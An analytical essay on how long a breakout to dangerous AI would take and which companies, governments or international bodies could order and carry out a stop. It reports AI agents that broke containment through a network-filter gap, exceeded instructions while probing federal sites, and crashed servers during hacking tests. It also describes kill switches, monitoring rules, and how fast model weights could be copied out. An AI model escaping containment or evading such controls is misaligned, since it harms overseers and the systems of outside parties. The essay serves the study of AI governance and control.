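*AI breakout time*, an essay written before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, takes the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. The essay recommends a breakout time of two to three years for AI, so that governments will probably have at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. Each improvement in AI speeds up the next, whereas every pound of enriched uranium takes the same work to make. An AI that is 80 per cent of the way to being dangerous may therefore be harmless in itself but leave too little time before the last 20 per cent is done.

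The essay therefore proposes that companies destroy some of their best models, including GPT-6. This would gain at most six to eight months, because anyone could start again from downloadable models that are only that far behind. Governments could also keep the breakout time the same while allowing stronger models with fewer chips, or weaker models with more.

The time available to act depends heavily on the number of chips. Suppose a government with 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly China's estimated stock, expels the inspectors and uses all its chips for a single training run. Nobody knows how large a run superintelligence would need, so the table gives three sizes. It leaves out the time for research before the run and for improving the AI afterwards.

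| Chips still working | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 10 days | 3 months | 3 years |
| 280,000 | 3 months | 3 years | 28 years |

The first row describes chips left in monitored sites, as in MIRI's draft. Monitoring alerts other governments that the breakout has begun but does not slow it down. Scher and colleagues accept this weakness and rely on governments being determined enough to intervene quickly.

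The second row shows what happens if other governments can disable nine chips in ten. Kokotajlo proposes chips that need a regular code from the rival country. The rival could disable them by withholding the next code, so *E* would be very short. *D* might not be, because the other country would likely respond by withholding its own codes. A government planning a breakout would also try to defeat the mechanism beforehand, and chips made before the agreement would not have it.

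Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, as in Plan S, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, with optics that only the German company Carl Zeiss can make. A country starting from nothing would have to learn to make both the machines and the optics, and its purchases and recruitment would be hard to hide.

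Better algorithms could make that decade much shorter. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 10²⁸ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP after ten years, which 16 surviving H100s could do in ten months. So the long breakout time depends on the ban on research as much as on the lack of factories.

### What a pause by one party buys

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to help develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

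In November, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own, postponing pretraining, the main phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

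Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that postponing Anthropic's training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff and existing AIs would keep looking for better methods in the meantime, and the postponed run could use whatever they found. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay. The figure also excludes the safety gained by making the AI impossible to steal, which was Amodei's main aim for the six weeks.

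Restricting the research itself has more effect. Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this rule applied throughout the intelligence explosion, it would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and AIs able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With Amodei's 60 to 90 days instead of 14, the first delay would be about two months and the second about three and a half to five months.

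*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate that the two-week wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. These delays are longer than a single wait because each new generation of AI has to wait. They are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for, because researchers can keep working with the previous generation, which is only slightly worse.

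OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. No one would train a model that predicted text better than the limit until people could understand and monitor AIs well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but rank it below other ways of slowing down. Companies can improve their AIs after pretraining, and they can also manipulate the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could score badly and still be extremely capable.

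A pause by the whole United States would gain more time, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. By the illustrative times above, governments could use their existing powers within six months, but could not agree on a treaty and collect the chips.

Lifland would pause anyway, as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The danger is that the United States would by then have used up most of its lead, leaving less time for safety work than if it had saved the pause for later. Lifland argues that safety needs many years of work, far more than the lead could provide, so the lead is worth using up for a chance of an agreement.

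## Who could order a stop and carry it out?

However long the warning, someone has to order the stop and someone has to carry it out. To do this, an institution needs legal authority over the project, information about it before launch, technical staff who can interpret that information, and a rule, set in advance, for how much evidence justifies a stop. It also needs a way to carry out the order, which in practice means control over the computers or the people who run them. Its staff should have rehearsed a stop. Finally, it needs a way to lift the order, because officials who can't undo a stop will hesitate to order one.

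In December 2026 nobody had all seven. Three of the strongest candidates compare roughly as follows:

| | OpenAI, over its own models | US Commerce Department | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Full | Over exports | Over models for the EU market; over research, disputed |
| Information | Full access, incomplete monitoring | Mostly what companies volunteer | Can demand documents and test models |
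| Technical staff | Many | Few | Some |
| Decision rule | Pause unless staff can clear an alert in 30 minutes | Unpublished | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Means of execution | Central off switch | Letters backed by penalties | Orders backed by fines |
| Rehearsal | Real pauses in 2026 | One real order, in June 2026 | No stop order so far |
| Lifting the order | Management decides | The secretary decides | The Commission decides and courts can review |

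### A company and its own models

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was training an AI agent to search the web. OpenAI meant it to see only a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and searched for further weaknesses.

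The wider pause came several days after the escape. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after a disclosure on 25 September that other agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so most of the paused work seems to have stopped for about six days.

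OpenAI now has a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system breaks down, which is sensible because an AI that disabled the off switch would also halt itself. This design matters because the company's "kill switch" failed in September, according to the headline on TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

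The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the steps OpenAI introduced in August for reaching that decision. Automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they must pause the run immediately. The rule rightly makes stopping the default when people are unsure. But this process can take an hour, and a large AI's parameters could be copied out over a fast connection in minutes.

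OpenAI adopted the rule after a summer in which it had everything else it needed to stop its tests. The September 2026 update from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The July attack on Hugging Face, another company's platform, came soon afterwards. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests.

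OpenAI's managers can stop one of its models, and so can the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits when they decide on safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had formally asked for delays to two models and had met no resistance.

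The committee has real authority but is poorly equipped to use it in an emergency. Its members are part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that they have their own staff. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The memorandum also gives the committee a right of approval over safety in model development, but the contract that defines this right is not public. If this right covers only releases, the committee could not stop an AI that escaped during training.

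### "Stop and assist"

When one company halts, its competitors can carry on. OpenAI's charter offers an unusual remedy. If another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to assist it instead of competing with it. The parties would work out the details case by case, but the charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

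The promise in OpenAI's charter still stands as a principle, but it is not legally binding. California and Delaware made OpenAI keep the charter when it restructured in October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

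The clause would be hard to apply even if it were binding. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is ahead, and the race is so close that the leader is hard to identify. If the forecasts of full automation by 2028 are right, several projects might already meet the two-year test. If OpenAI did stand down, its other competitors could still continue.

### The order of 12 June 2026

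Governments can force companies to stop. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everybody (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

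The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. It takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, relied on two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

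Both grounds were weak. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered the whole world. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled export, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that using software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who questions a model sees only its answers, never its parameters or code, so this is hard to call a "release" of technology. The department might reply that foreign rivals can train their own models on the answers. But its rules exempt finished software from the same provision, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it.

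The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find too.

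The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he ended the controls, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) records. Users got the models back on 1 July. Anthropic had added safeguards by then, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress had asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. A company that receives a similar order will therefore have little idea how to get it lifted.

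The episode shows that the American government can cut off worldwide access to a leading AI product in an evening under existing laws. It is much weaker evidence that the government could stop a superintelligence before launch. Both models were already on sale, Anthropic obeyed without resisting, and its American staff could lawfully go on using and improving the models. The worldwide shutdown was also a side effect, since a company that could check nationality would have kept its American customers.

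The department could send a similar letter about an unreleased model. Its legal basis would be stronger, because employees who handle a model's parameters do have access to the technology itself. The letter would lock out foreign researchers, who are a large part of the staff at American AI companies, and might nearly halt a project. But Rozenshtein notes that it could also exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

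### Powers to look before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It told national security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment (Reddy 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release.

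The framework is less voluntary than it sounds. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes to pressure from the administration. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part (S&P Global, 2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what result would lead officials to block a model.

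Thirty days would give officials time to test an AI for dangerous hacking skills, but the test could come months too late if the AI might escape before release.

Kessler also told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and were not required to. When a member asked whether his bureau had analysed the danger itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024, enough for 40 employees if each costs $250,000 a year. Britain started its institute with £100 million. Kessler's bureau was asking for $301 million for enforcement. If these figures are any guide, the United States spends far more on enforcing such orders than on finding out whether they are justified.

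The European Union has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will reach it, so officials may hear about a large model before its training ends.

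The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest a broader reading of the Act, in which the developer's duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month, which may eventually let a court decide the question.

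Even on the broader reading, the Act does not cover military AI, and a developer that never offers a model in Europe may have no obligations to the Commission. If the Commission withdraws a model from the European market, it can still run in a data centre in Texas.

### Rehearsals

Government exercises for AI emergencies have mostly practised responding after something has gone wrong. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours working through an attack on an AI system. After a second exercise that September, CISA published a guide to voluntarily sharing information about such incidents. The guide doesn't give anyone the power to shut down a project.

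RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises (2025) came closer to simulating a loss of control. Players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, they faced a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign state, criminals or an AI acting on its own was responsible. Their response depended heavily on whom they blamed, and they needed technical analysis faster than the government could supply it. A real government would probably have the same trouble. Officials have long experience of deterring states with threats such as sanctions, which can't be used against an escaped AI.

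Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani and colleagues, 2025), recommended that governments and companies agree in advance on warning signs, whom to alert and how to contain an AI. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a small example of such planning inside one company.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on a larger number of games, the 43 sessions they had run over four years of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about governments and AI companies. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These findings are facilitators' impressions of people who knew they were playing, so they are better evidence of what players overlook than of what governments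 would do.

### Inspectors who cannot give orders

No international body can order an AI project to stop. The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has about 2,500 staff, legal rights to inspect and decades of practice. But the IAEA can't close a nuclear plant. Its board of 35 countries can find a state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

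The process of enforcing nuclear safeguards is slow. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant became public. Iran continued to enrich uranium.

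The Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty would have the power the IAEA lacks, because members would agree beforehand to obey its limits. The draft's emergency procedure would also be far quicker than anything in the Iranian case. But the IAEA's board can outvote a suspected state, while the United States and China would each have a veto under MIRI's draft, so the design would work best against a third country.

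The Security Council can bind every country, but the United States and China can veto its decisions. On 23 September the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Altman told the Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. He asked for common standards, rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments. These measures would improve information and decision rules but give nobody new authority to stop a project. In the same week Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

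### The vulnerable world

Bostrom gave the most general argument for stronger institutions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought people had avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care.

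The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he meant harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. The default condition has three features. States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. The world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

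Bostrom described several kinds of black ball. One puts mass destruction within reach of individuals, as would happen if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen. A second gives powerful states a reason to strike first. A third gives millions of people a reason to do things that are disastrous in total, though each act is harmless by itself. A fourth is dangerous in a way its makers do not know about. For example, the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the expected six because its designers had misjudged a nuclear reaction. An unfriendly superintelligence would mostly belong to the fourth kind, though the race to build it resembles the second.

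Preventive policing protects against the first kind, and global governance against the second and third. To show how far such policing might have to go, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Computers would screen the recordings, and officers would intervene if something looked dangerous. He did not recommend this, and warned that merely building such a system creates a risk of totalitarian rule. He also did not say that the hypothesis was true, but concluded that if it is, a world without both capacities will eventually be destroyed, and that building them takes time.

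A ban on superintelligence would need something close to Bostrom's device only if better algorithms made superintelligence possible on a home computer. His argument is strongest in that case, although the remedy he proposes would also be hardest to accept then.

Critics have attacked Bostrom's remedy, global governance and surveillance, more than his vulnerable world hypothesis. Hanson warned in 2018 that a world government could destroy humanity through a single bad decision, whereas competing states are unlikely to all make the same mistake at once. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argued that civilisation could also collapse because its systems have become too complex and interdependent, even if nobody invents a technology that destroys it. A worldwide monitoring system would add to that interdependence. Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an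 urn is also slightly misleading, because some inventions protect against others. A vaccine or a secure operating system can make a dangerous technology less harmful if it comes in time. Such defences offer little protection against superintelligence unless people solve alignment first.

### Wrong orders

Any institution that can stop a dangerous project will sometimes stop a harmless one. Suppose that a wrong stop costs *S*, that failing to stop a dangerous project costs *L*, and that the project is dangerous with probability *p*. If a stop is certain to work, it is worth ordering when

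*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*).

A needless stop does more harm the longer it lasts. If it does 1 unit of harm a week and a disaster does 1,000, a week's stop is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.1 per cent. A year's stop needs a chance of about 5 per cent, and a five-year stop about 21 per cent. Officials should therefore be able to order a short stop on weak evidence, and the order should lapse unless they find stronger evidence. The 30-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft works this way, but the June letter to Anthropic had no expiry date.

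Frequent false alarms also wear down the people who have to respond. If a company's monitors check 100,000 jobs a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, staff receive ten false alarms daily. After a month of these, they will be inclined to clear the next alarm quickly.

A stop order can also be used to punish a company. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months before the June letter, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". This doesn't prove that the motive was political, and Kessler said the order rested on a risk evaluation. But the government published neither the evaluation nor a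 standard, so nobody outside could check. Days before the letter, Amodei had himself proposed letting the government block models that outside testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

Courts are badly placed to correct a short-lived order. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the ordinary law on challenging government decisions, so a company has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Judges may also disagree with each other. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court elsewhere upheld a similar measure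 taken under a different law.

Review could instead focus on the decision to restart. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The reactor was already shut down for refuelling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not let it restart until March 2004. Under a similar rule for AI, a company could halt in seconds on its own judgement but would need an outsider's consent to resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a weaker rule, under which companies would have to document their safety measures before continuing a major run of reinforcement learning. An outside reviewer might have questioned the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The drawback is that companies would be slower to stop if they needed permission to restart.
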